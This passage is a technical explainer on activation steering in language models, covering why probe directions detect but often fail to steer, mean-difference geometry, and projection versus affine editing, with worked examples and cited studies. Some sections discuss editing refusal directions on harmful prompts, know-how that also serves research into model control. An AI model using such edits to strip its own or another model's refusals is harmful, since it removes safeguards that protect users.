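# Why steering against a probe direction can fail to suppress a behaviour in language models

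## Probes, steering vectors and what counts as suppressing a behaviour

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from a language model's internal state whether some property is present, such as whether a statement is false or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Steering means altering that internal state while the model is running to change what it writes. A trained probe supplies a direction in the space of internal states along which examples with a behaviour separate from examples without it. Subtracting that direction sometimes suppresses the behaviour, as one might expect. In other published cases, the behaviour has stayed the same or become more frequent, or the text has become incoherent.

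Even when a probe separates two kinds of input perfectly, its accuracy doesn't show whether steering will increase or reduce a behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, about real things and invented ones (such as the capital of "Norlandia"). From the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. But when the team added the difference between the two groups' average internal states while the model was answering, it refused less and fabricated more. A different detecting direction, which they assembled by hand from the model's output vocabulary, reduced fabrication.

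### Activations, probes and the mean difference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and carries that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $f_l$ is what layer $l$ computes, which also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation, written $h$. Gemma 2-2B-it has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 coordinates. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can add a vector in the same way. A vector added at layer 12 becomes part of layer 13's input, just as layer 11's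 output does.

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the behaviour, runs the model on them, records $h$ at a chosen layer and token (often the last token of the prompt), and fits weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that the score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

comes out high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each coordinate by its weight and sums. Logistic regression, a common fitting method, also passes the score through an S-shaped function to give a probability. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the probe direction $v$, a vector of length one, and $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation extends along it.

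Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (AUC in some papers), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. A probe can therefore have a perfect AUROC even when the separation between positive and negative examples is a very small part of the activation.

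A simpler way to get a direction skips the classifier and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

This is the mean difference. It depends only on the two averages, whereas a probe's weights also depend on how activations vary within each group.

### Subtracting and projecting out

Subtraction takes the same amount from every activation:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

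The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Since $v$ has length one, the component along it falls from $v \cdot h$ to $v \cdot h - \alpha$. Projecting out takes away exactly what is there:

$$h' = h - v\,(v \cdot h)$$

and the component along $v$ becomes zero, whatever it was before.

Suppose two activations have components of 9 and 2 along $v$. Subtracting with $\alpha = 5$ reduces them to 4 and −3. The probe may still flag the first, and the second could now be lower than anything the model produces on ordinary text. Projecting out $v$ sets both to 0. Neither operation changes the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$, so any information about the behaviour in that part remains.

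The formulas do not specify a layer or a token, and practice varies a good deal. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, add their vector at one layer and at a few token positions of the prompt. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shift the outputs of 48 selected attention heads (the components of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) before those outputs join the stream, and they repeat the shift for every token the model generates. Galeone and colleagues steer during generation at layers 20 to 25. Researchers who project a direction out often do so at every layer and every token, since any later layer can add a component along $v$ again. Li and colleagues measure $\alpha$ in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, while Galeone and colleagues use the activations'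 own units, so an $\alpha$ of 15, which occurs in both papers, does not represent the same size of shift.

### Detecting, pushing, removing

A statement such as "this direction represents refusal" can make three claims, each of which needs its own experiment: that the direction detects refusal, that steering along it changes refusal, and that removing it stops refusal.

Whether a probe detects a property depends only on recorded activations and their labels, not on the later layers that produce the text. A probe can therefore decode a property along a direction the model doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used ordinary least squares to fit a probe for people's birth years to Meta's Llama-2-7B. On the data it was fitted to, the probe predicted the year better than the other directions they compared. They then copied one person's value along the probe direction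 into another person's activation, which should have moved the model's answer towards the first person's birth year. On average, the answer was as far from that year as it was without the change.

Pushing activations along $v$ tests whether that shift is enough to change the behaviour. High detection scores do not reliably predict the result. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports probes with AUROCs of 0.996 to 1.00, but a steering success rate of 65.3% on the model Qwen. Probes at two of Qwen's layers detected empathy equally well, yet steering worked 75% of the time at one and 58.3% at the other. Another model, Dolphin, could almost always be steered towards empathy but broke down when the experimenters tried to steer it away, so success in one direction does not imply success in the other. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no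 meaningful relation between how well steering worked and the distance between positive and negative activations.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares such a probe to a fuel gauge, whose reading helps predict how a trip will end even though pushing the needle does not fill the tank. His probes predicted whether a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model would answer correctly. He then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weight vector and the mean difference, but none consistently changed the success rate. His evaluations were small, and they do not show that every steering attempt would fail.

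Removing the component along $v$ tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. If the model still refuses at the same rate, either it was not relying on that component or it could produce refusals without it. A successful push is weaker evidence of necessity than it looks, because a large enough vector moves the activation somewhere new, and the later layers respond to the changed activation, including along directions that the model does not normally use. Subtraction with a large $\alpha$ is a push of this kind, because it goes well past removing the component. A push that works is enough if the goal is only to suppress the behaviour, but concluding that the probe found what the model uses also requires the removal test.

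### What a measured suppression has to show

An intervention can easily make a behaviour rarer by making the model useless. For example, a model that repeats one word forever no longer refuses requests, but it doesn't answer them either. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "I have no comment" every time, so Li and colleagues report the truthfulness score multiplied by an informativeness score.

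A fall in the behaviour therefore counts as suppression only if the model still writes text that makes sense and keeps its other abilities. Turner and colleagues measured both toxicity and fluency when they steered OPT, an older model from Meta, away from toxic text. Average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a disfluency score, where lower is better, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. To measure side effects on unrelated text, Li and colleagues ran the steered model on ordinary web pages and measured how far its next-token probabilities had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. Steering towards truthfulness raised the combined score of the model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%, with a divergence of 0.61. It raised Vicuna's score from 51.5% to 74.0%, but with a larger divergence of 1.41.

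The remaining requirement is a comparison with random vectors of the same size. Any sufficiently large vector disrupts a model, and a disrupted model may well show less of the behaviour being measured. Kirin trained one steering adapter by reinforcement learning. Its reward rose during training, but on 12 held-out tasks the adapter did no better than a random vector of the same size.

Galeone and colleagues also report a case that passes. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma 2-2B-it always wraps it in the marks that set off a block of code. The team took a direction from the output vocabulary that favours an opening brace over those marks and added it at strength 3.5. The wrapping disappeared on every query, all the JSON was valid, and all the answers were correct. None of 100 random directions of matched size had any effect. These are the right measurements, although the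 questions were sums like 73 + 28, which are only a light test of the model's other abilities.

### History: how probe directions came to be used for steering

Probing began as a way to measure what a network had learned. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to work in 2015 that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. Other groups soon did the same with the internal states of translation systems. If a classifier could predict a property, the network seemed to have learned it.

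In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only learn by memorising, and compared the results with real part-of-speech tagging on the language model ELMo. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's accuracy on the real task was therefore better evidence about the model, though it could still memorise a good deal. The experiment did not test whether the model used the information the probe found.

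Belinkov made that last question central and reviewed two early attempts to answer it by intervening on the model. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's internal states, and the model got better at test sentences that depend on subject–verb agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues repeatedly projected out probe directions and found that properties a probe reads well can often be removed without making the model's predictions much worse. They concluded that probes do not always find features the model uses. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first experiment shifted the model's internal states while the second removed information from them.

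Steering, meanwhile, began as a practical way to control a model's output. Turner and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Dathathri and colleagues as an early antecedent. It used a classifier to perturb a model's activations so that the generated text would score higher on the classifier. In June 2023 Li and colleagues combined steering with linear probing. They trained a probe on each attention head, kept the heads with the most accurate probes, and considered two "natural choices" for the steering direction, the probe's weights and the mean difference. They argued for the weights on the grounds that moving along them amounts to one gradient step towards a higher predicted probability of truth. The gradient of $w \cdot h + b$ with respect to $h$ is $w$, so among all steps of a given length, the one along $w$ raises the probe's score most. But this calculation leaves out the layers that turn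 the activation into words.

"Inference-Time Intervention" found that steering with the probe's weights worked less well than steering with the mean difference. With each direction at its best strength, LLaMA-7B's combined score on TruthfulQA rose from 30.5% without steering to 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. The paper used the mean difference from then on and kept the probes for choosing which attention heads to steer.

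Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues published in August 2023, needed no probe. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and steered it by adding a multiple of the difference between the resulting activations. Rimsky and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged this difference over many pairs of prompts instead of using one pair, so their vector is a mean difference. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, October 2023) named the wider programme, divided it into reading and control, and presented better reading as a foundation for better control.

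That order of work became standard. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the field as reading followed by control. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) does the same, but adds that steering will work if the extracted vector accurately captures the model's own representation. Reusing a probe's weights for steering assumes that this condition holds, and there was already further evidence against doing so. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports a test that reflected each activation across a plane perpendicular to the probe's weights. Among the several kinds of probe tested, the mean difference again gave the direction with the strongest causal link to the model's output.

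## Why the best detecting direction is not the best steering direction

In the early steering experiments, the mean difference worked better than probe weights, and training the probes more carefully would not necessarily have changed this. Even with unlimited data, the best probe usually points in a different direction from the mean difference, because separating two groups well depends on the noise in the activations as well as on how the groups differ. A probe can put a large weight on a coordinate unrelated to the behaviour because that coordinate helps cancel noise in one that is related.

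### The best linear detector for two groups

Suppose the activations with a behaviour and those without it form two Gaussian clouds with different centres but the same shape. The mean difference $d$ is the vector between the centres. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the shape. Among examples with the same label, it gives the variance of each coordinate and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.

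A probe with weights $w$ gives the two groups average scores that differ by $w \cdot d$. Within each group, its scores have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. How well it separates the groups depends on the gap measured in standard deviations:

$$J(w) = \frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

For Gaussian clouds the AUROC is $\Phi(J/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. A larger $J$ always means a larger AUROC, so the best probe is the one that maximises $J$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

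$$(w^\top \Sigma w)\, d = (w \cdot d)\, \Sigma w$$

Both terms in brackets are ordinary numbers, so $\Sigma w$ has to point along $d$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d$$

Statisticians call this Fisher's linear discriminant. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the weights along noisy directions and uses the correlations between coordinates to cancel noise. The result is parallel to $d$ only if the noise along $d$ is uncorrelated with the noise perpendicular to $d$, and nothing about a language model guarantees that.

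Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, under these assumptions, the ideal solution for logistic regression is this same direction. With fewer examples than coordinates and only a weak penalty on large weights, a logistic probe instead tends towards the direction that leaves the widest margin between the groups. The formula is therefore a guide to what probes do, but it won't match every trained probe exactly.

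### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. $x_1$ drives the behaviour. Its average is +1 in examples with the behaviour and −1 in examples without it, and its standard deviation within each group is 1. $x_2$ has no effect on the behaviour and has the same average in both groups. Its standard deviation is 0.3, and its correlation with $x_1$ within each group is 0.9. $x_2$ could track something unrelated, such as prompt length, that also pushes $x_1$ up and down.

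The covariance of the two coordinates is 0.9 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.27, so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.27 \\ 0.27 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} d \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best probe scores an activation by $x_1 - 3x_2$. Given $x_2$, the best estimate of the noise in $x_1$ is $3x_2$ (the covariance 0.27 divided by the variance 0.09), and the probe subtracts that estimate. This cuts the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.19, so the probe separates the groups almost perfectly. To do this, it puts three times as much weight on the irrelevant coordinate as on the one that drives the behaviour.

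| | Mean difference, (1, 0) | Probe direction, (1, −3)/√10 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| Push needed to lower $x_1$ by 2 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Resulting shift in $x_2$ | 0 | 6 (20 standard deviations) |
| Class difference in $x_1$ left after projecting the direction out | 0% | 90% |
| AUROC of the best new probe afterwards | 0.5 | 0.90 |

An experimenter has to lower $x_1$ by 2 to turn an average positive example into an average negative one. Doing this along the probe direction takes a push of 6.3, which mostly changes $x_2$ and leaves it 20 standard deviations from its usual value. In a real model, the later layers would then receive an activation unlike any they received in training.

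An experimenter who relied on the probe's score would stop much earlier. A push of 0.63 lowers the score of an average positive example to that of an average negative one, so the probe would now class the example as negative. But the same push lowers $x_1$, the coordinate that drives the behaviour, only from 1 to 0.8.

Projecting out the probe direction has a similar result. Every activation now scores zero on the original probe, but the difference between the group averages only changes from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0.6). The average of $x_2$, which was the same in both groups, now differs between them, and a newly trained probe still separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.90.

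The example's conclusion depends on its assumption that $x_1$ alone drives the behaviour. If the later layers instead computed $x_1 - 3x_2$, the probe direction would be the most efficient way to steer. The later layers could plausibly do this, since a network can benefit from cancelling noise for the same reason a probe does. Recorded activations and labels are not enough to determine which combination the later layers use.

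An advantage of subtracting the whole mean difference $d$ between activations on positive and negative examples is that we don't need to know how the later layers use the activation. Suppose they respond to some weighted sum $u \cdot h$ of the activation $h$, with unknown weights $u$. The average of this sum differs between the two groups by $u \cdot d$, and subtracting $d$ from each positive example's activation removes exactly that difference, whatever $u$ is. If the probe direction isn't parallel to $d$, no multiple of it does this for every $u$. This argument applies only to averages and roughly linear responses, and $d$ includes everything that differed on average between the two sets of texts, whether or not it matters for the behaviour.

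### Recovering the mean difference from a probe

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained linear decoders on brain recordings to learn which parts of the brain carried the signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, illustrates it with two measurements. One is the quantity to predict minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. Their sum is exactly the quantity, so the best decoder gives both a weight of 1, even though the noise is unrelated to the quantity.

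Haufe and colleagues published a correction in 2014. Multiplying a decoder's weights by the covariance of the data gives what they call the activation pattern, which describes how the recordings change when the quantity changes. (For decoders with several outputs the formula has one more factor, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* sets out. With a single probe that factor only changes the pattern's length.)

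Applied to the best probe, the correction gives back the mean difference. Let $p$ be the share of positive examples. The covariance of all the activations together, $\Sigma_h$, consists of the variation within the groups and the variation between them:

$$\Sigma_h = \Sigma + p(1-p)\, d\, d^\top$$

Multiplying by the probe's weights then gives

$$\Sigma_h \Sigma^{-1} d = \left(1 + p(1-p)\, d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d\right) d$$

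The term in brackets is a number, so the pattern points along $d$. In the two-coordinate example with groups of equal size, multiplying (1, −3) by $\Sigma_h$ gives (1.19, 0), so the noise coordinate is zero.

The pattern also depends less than the probe's weights on which examples the researcher collected. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a check of this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers trained each probe five times, each time holding out a different part of the data, and compared the two versions that agreed least. The median cosine between those versions (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the probe's weights. It was 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference. The researchers therefore built their own directions from averages.

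*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that projecting out a direction $v$ of length one to remove a property changes the difference between the group averages from $d$ to $d - v\,(v \cdot d)$, which is zero only if $v$ is parallel to $d$. Projecting out the pattern therefore leaves nothing for another linear probe to detect, whereas projecting out a probe's weights removes only the quantity that probe was using.

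### Why weights and displacements are different kinds of object

A probe is a function that takes an activation and returns a score. A steering vector is a displacement, the difference between two activations. In code, the probe's weights and the steering vector are lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to use one as the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish them by how they transform when the coordinates change. If every activation $h$ becomes $Ah$ for some invertible matrix $A$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$. The probe's weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top} w$, the inverse transpose of $A$ times $w$, to keep the scores the same.

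In the two-coordinate example, changing the units of $x_2$ changes the effect of steering along the probe's weights but not the effect of steering along the mean difference. If $x_2$ is recorded in units one tenth the size, its values become ten times larger, but the activations carry the same information. The probe that gives the same scores now has weights (1, −0.3), while the mean difference is still (2, 0). Lowering $x_1$ by 2 along the new weights shifts $x_2$ by 0.6 of the new units, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Along the old weights, the same change in $x_1$ shifted $x_2$ by 20 standard deviations.

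Yao and colleagues show that no rule for turning weights into displacements works consistently in every coordinate system. The conversion requires a metric, meaning a definition of length and angle, and the result then holds only under changes of coordinates that preserve that metric. The penalty on large weights used in most probe training also depends on a metric, because it penalises a weight of a given size equally on every coordinate.

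The gradient argument for steering along the weights in "Inference-Time Intervention" depends on the same choice, because it holds only when the size of a shift is measured by its ordinary length in the coordinates of the residual stream. If size is instead measured by how unusual the shift is compared with the variation within each group, the steepest step is $\Sigma w$, which for the best probe is the mean difference. In the example, lowering the score by the full gap between the groups takes a shift of 4.6 standard deviations along the mean difference and 5.0 along the weights. These sizes are similar, but the shift along the mean difference moves $x_1$ ten times as far.

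In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed another metric, the causal inner product, which relates the representations used for probing to those used for steering. But experimenters usually add their steering vectors in the ordinary coordinates of the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker note that experiments are then needed to determine whether the best probe direction is also the best steering direction.

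The distinction also matters when researchers transfer directions from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of three models, using neutral text. The map from model A to model B can be applied directly to a steering vector, but using A's probe on B requires mapping B's activations back into A's space. Probes transferred this way kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. When probes were mapped as if they were steering vectors, the figure was −10% to 17% for Gemma as the target and 62–87% for LLaMA or Qwen. For steering with the mean difference, mapping it as a steering vector worked better than mapping it as a probe in all twelve comparisons.

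### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Two early comparisons, "Inference-Time Intervention" and Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study of true and false statements, found that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. In 2025, the steering benchmark AxBench found that the two directions can detect equally well but have different effects when used to steer. These comparisons used two fixed directions at a chosen steering strength, so they could not show whether a direction between the two would steer better, or whether the better one worked only because it disturbed the model more.

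Sadeghi and Becker addressed both problems in November 2026. They built a continuous family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and $w_\lambda$ is the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction adjusts more and more for the covariance, as a probe does. Some $\lambda$ is necessary in any case, because activations have thousands of coordinates and the number of examples is smaller, so the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse. They state $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, and tested 13 values from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$ along with the mean difference itself.

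The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer slightly before the middle. The truthfulness experiments used TruthfulQA and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment experiments used Yelp reviews and measured the shift towards words like "great" and away from words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

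They also measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then compared the directions' steering effects at the strengths where this side effect reached the same small value, so that no direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction. Detection peaked near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, steering peaked at a larger $\lambda$ than detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In four of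 those 59, the ranges of near-best directions for detecting and for steering overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where even the mean difference didn't steer.

The gap varied by concept and model. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% of the mean difference's steering effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times the effect), and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better than the mean difference.

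Much of the sentiment result came from computing the directions on one kind of text and steering on another. In the main runs, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts made of the first 24 words and the closing phrase. In a control experiment, they computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ then steered sentiment only 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference. The advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

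| Concept | Model | Predicted from the angle | Measured | Measured with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

*Steering effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ as a fraction of the mean difference's effect, at the same side effect.*

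In the last column, the 0.22 for sentiment in LLaMA belongs to a direction that was no longer the best detector, because the best probe moved to $32\tau$ with the shorter texts. The ratio for truthfulness in Gemma rose above 1 because the mean difference became much weaker when the experimenters dropped an instruction from the prompt. In all six cases, the best steering direction still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did.

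The column of predictions tests the geometric explanation. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. A direction's effect should then depend on its cosine with the mean difference and on how hard one can push before reaching the allowed side effect. At the probe end of the family, the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the allowed side effect, which isn't enough to make up for the low cosines. Across the family, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for Gemma throughout, and for the intermediate sentiment directions in LLaMA and Qwen, so some of the push at right angles to the mean difference evidently affected the behaviour too.

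A direction that detects poorly can also steer. In Gemma, the mean difference barely detects truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) or sentiment (0.63), but it steers both. According to Sadeghi and Becker, much of its length lies along directions that neither detect nor steer. A researcher who ranked steering directions by AUROC would have discarded the mean difference.

### How far the result extends

No other direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main truthfulness runs, but some intermediate direction did at other layers of all three models. An intermediate direction also beat it in LLaMA and Qwen when the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, although the rotation acted more strongly on the task texts for some directions than for others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a similar method, which starts from the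 mean difference and removes the parts along which unrelated classes vary more than the target class does. Steering may therefore benefit from some adjustment for covariance, but less adjustment than the best detector uses.

The choice of direction matters less for some concepts. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards answering "I don't know" on questions about mostly obscure facts. They counted only errors where the model didn't repeat the same wrong answer consistently. In LLaMA, the mean difference turned 44% of these errors into abstentions, and the probe direction turned 32%. In Qwen the figures were 30% and 28%, and in Gemma both were 18%. The best probes for this concept lay between $3\tau$ and $32\tau$, some way towards the mean difference.

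The pushes in these experiments were also very gentle. Their side effect was at most 0.0028, whereas the divergences in "Inference-Time Intervention", on different models and text, were more than 200 times as large. The experiments only tested pushes towards truth, positive sentiment or abstention, and for truth and sentiment the researchers measured shifts in probability, not what the model went on to write. For small pushes, subtracting a direction should have roughly the opposite effect of adding it, so a direction that barely promotes a behaviour should barely suppress it either. That reasoning doesn't apply to the much larger pushes that people often use to suppress a behaviour.

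Discriminants may also steer badly because researchers cannot estimate them well. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested the discriminant as a steering vector in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-27B, and attributes its weaker performance to the large number of samples needed for a reliable covariance estimate. Estimation error probably makes steering worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes reached AUROCs of about 0.96 on unseen examples, so their covariance estimates were good enough for detection. Yet in two of the three models, steering with the probes had only a fifth to a quarter of the effect of steering with the mean difference. The discriminant also steers worse in the two-coordinate example, which has no estimation error.

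### Steering along the pattern instead of the weights

If a probe's weights are the wrong steering direction and Haufe's pattern is the right one, steering along the pattern should work better. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), using small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained from scratch on an artificial task. The models were given a sequence of numbered positions, each with one of two labels, and had to predict the labels of other positions. Usually a threshold explained the labels, but in some sequences the rule was an interval. A probe on the residual stream estimated how strongly the evidence favoured an interval, and the behaviour studied was the step at which the model's predictions switched to the interval rule.

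The researchers pushed the residual stream along the probe's weights, along the weights multiplied by the covariance (which they call the encoding direction), and along random directions. They set the size of each push by how far it moved the probe's score, up to 32 units either way. Pushing along the weights had no effect on when the model switched. Larger pushes along the encoding directions shifted the switch steadily further, while random pushes of the same length did not. The weights were nearly perpendicular to the encoding directions, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.06.

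However, the comparison is uneven because the pushes differ in length. The two kinds of direction are nearly perpendicular, so moving the score by a given amount takes a push 17 to 33 times as long along the encoding direction as along the weights. The largest push along the weights was therefore only about as long as a push of 1 or 2 units along the encoding direction. The researchers had decided in advance to count a direction as effective if a push of 1 unit shifted the switch by at least one step. None of the directions, including the encoding directions, met that standard.

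Larger pushes had an effect but were not selective. The team had trained some of the models further without any interval sequences, and these models then adopted the interval rule late. A push of 32 units along an encoding direction cut the average delay from 6.4 steps to 3.1 in one group of these models and from 5.6 to 3.8 in another. It also made the models switch to the interval rule on sequences where a threshold was correct.

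## Subtracting a direction, projecting it out, and resetting it to a reference value

Steering against a well-chosen direction can still fail if it leaves the activation's component along that direction at the wrong value. Subtracting the direction, projecting it out and resetting it all change only this component, $v \cdot h$, but they leave it at different values.

| Operation | Formula | Component along $v$ afterwards |
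|---|---|---|
| Subtract | $h' = h - \alpha v$ | $v \cdot h - \alpha$ |
| Project out | $h' = h - v\,(v \cdot h)$ | 0 |
| Reset to $c$ | $h' = h - v\,(v \cdot h) + c\,v$ | $c$ |

Unlike subtraction, resetting gives every activation the same component along the probe direction, and the experimenter can choose its value, $c$. Projecting out is a reset with $c = 0$, but training does not ensure that a component of zero corresponds to the absence of the behaviour.

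### Why zero can be the wrong target

Suppose the average component along $v$ is −1 on text with the behaviour and −5 on text without it. The direction points towards the behaviour, since −1 is greater than −5, but both averages are negative. A probe's bias $b$ accounts for this by placing the dividing line at −3, but projecting out sets the component to 0 regardless of $b$.

| | Average with the behaviour | Average without it |
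|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −1 | −5 |
| Subtract 4 | −5 | −9 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to −5 | −5 | −5 |

Projecting out the direction sets every activation's component to zero, which is above both the average without the behaviour (−5) and the average with it (−1). On a scale where −5 is level 0 of the behaviour and −1 is level 1, zero is level 1.25. If later layers respond to this component, the model will show the behaviour more often, even on prompts where it was absent before. Subtracting 4 moves the average positive example to −5, but it also moves the average negative example to −9, well below its normal value. Only resetting the component to −5 leaves both averages at −5.

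With averages of 9 and 5, projecting out would overshoot the other way, to level −1.25. Projecting out gives the right value only if the average without the behaviour is close to zero.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is unlikely in general, because activations often lie far from the origin and the typical level of most behaviours isn't "none". (An affine function is a linear function plus a constant.) Their method, affine concept editing, takes $v$ along the mean difference $d$ and adds the missing constant:

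$$h' = h - v\,(v \cdot h) + v\,(v \cdot \bar{h}_{\text{without}}) + \beta d$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ sets the component to its average value when the behaviour is absent, and $\beta = 1$ sets it to its average value when the behaviour is present. In the example, $\beta = 0.5$ would give −3. Projecting out keeps only the first two terms of the formula, while ordinary steering with the mean difference keeps the first and the last.

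Marshall and colleagues tested affine editing on refusal in ten open models, using harmful and harmless prompts. When they only added the mean difference, the outcome still depended on the prompt. Llama 3 8B could refuse a harmful request at a strength where it answered a harmless one, because the same amount is added however large the component already is. With affine editing, the refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt were much closer at each value of $\beta$, though not identical. In some models, no method fully controlled refusal.

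Projecting out had a worse effect on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. It made the model produce strings of unrelated characters, whereas affine editing gave readable text. The two edits differ only by a constant vector, so the model became incoherent because of where projecting out left the activations. The published comparison is a single sample response, but the researchers also inspected the activations and found that projecting out was far too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

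An edited activation can still be atypical when the average is right. Suppose components along $v$ have a standard deviation of 2 with the behaviour and 0.5 without it. After subtracting 4, a positive example that began one standard deviation above its average ends at −3, which is four standard deviations above the average negative example. Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, note that matching the averages leaves the covariances unchanged. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) shows that, for Gaussian groups, shifting by the mean difference is the best way to turn one group into the other if their covariances are equal, but that the best way also involves stretching or rotation if they are unequal. A reset leaves too little variation, since it removes even the normal variation along $v$.

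### Fixed pushes and target values

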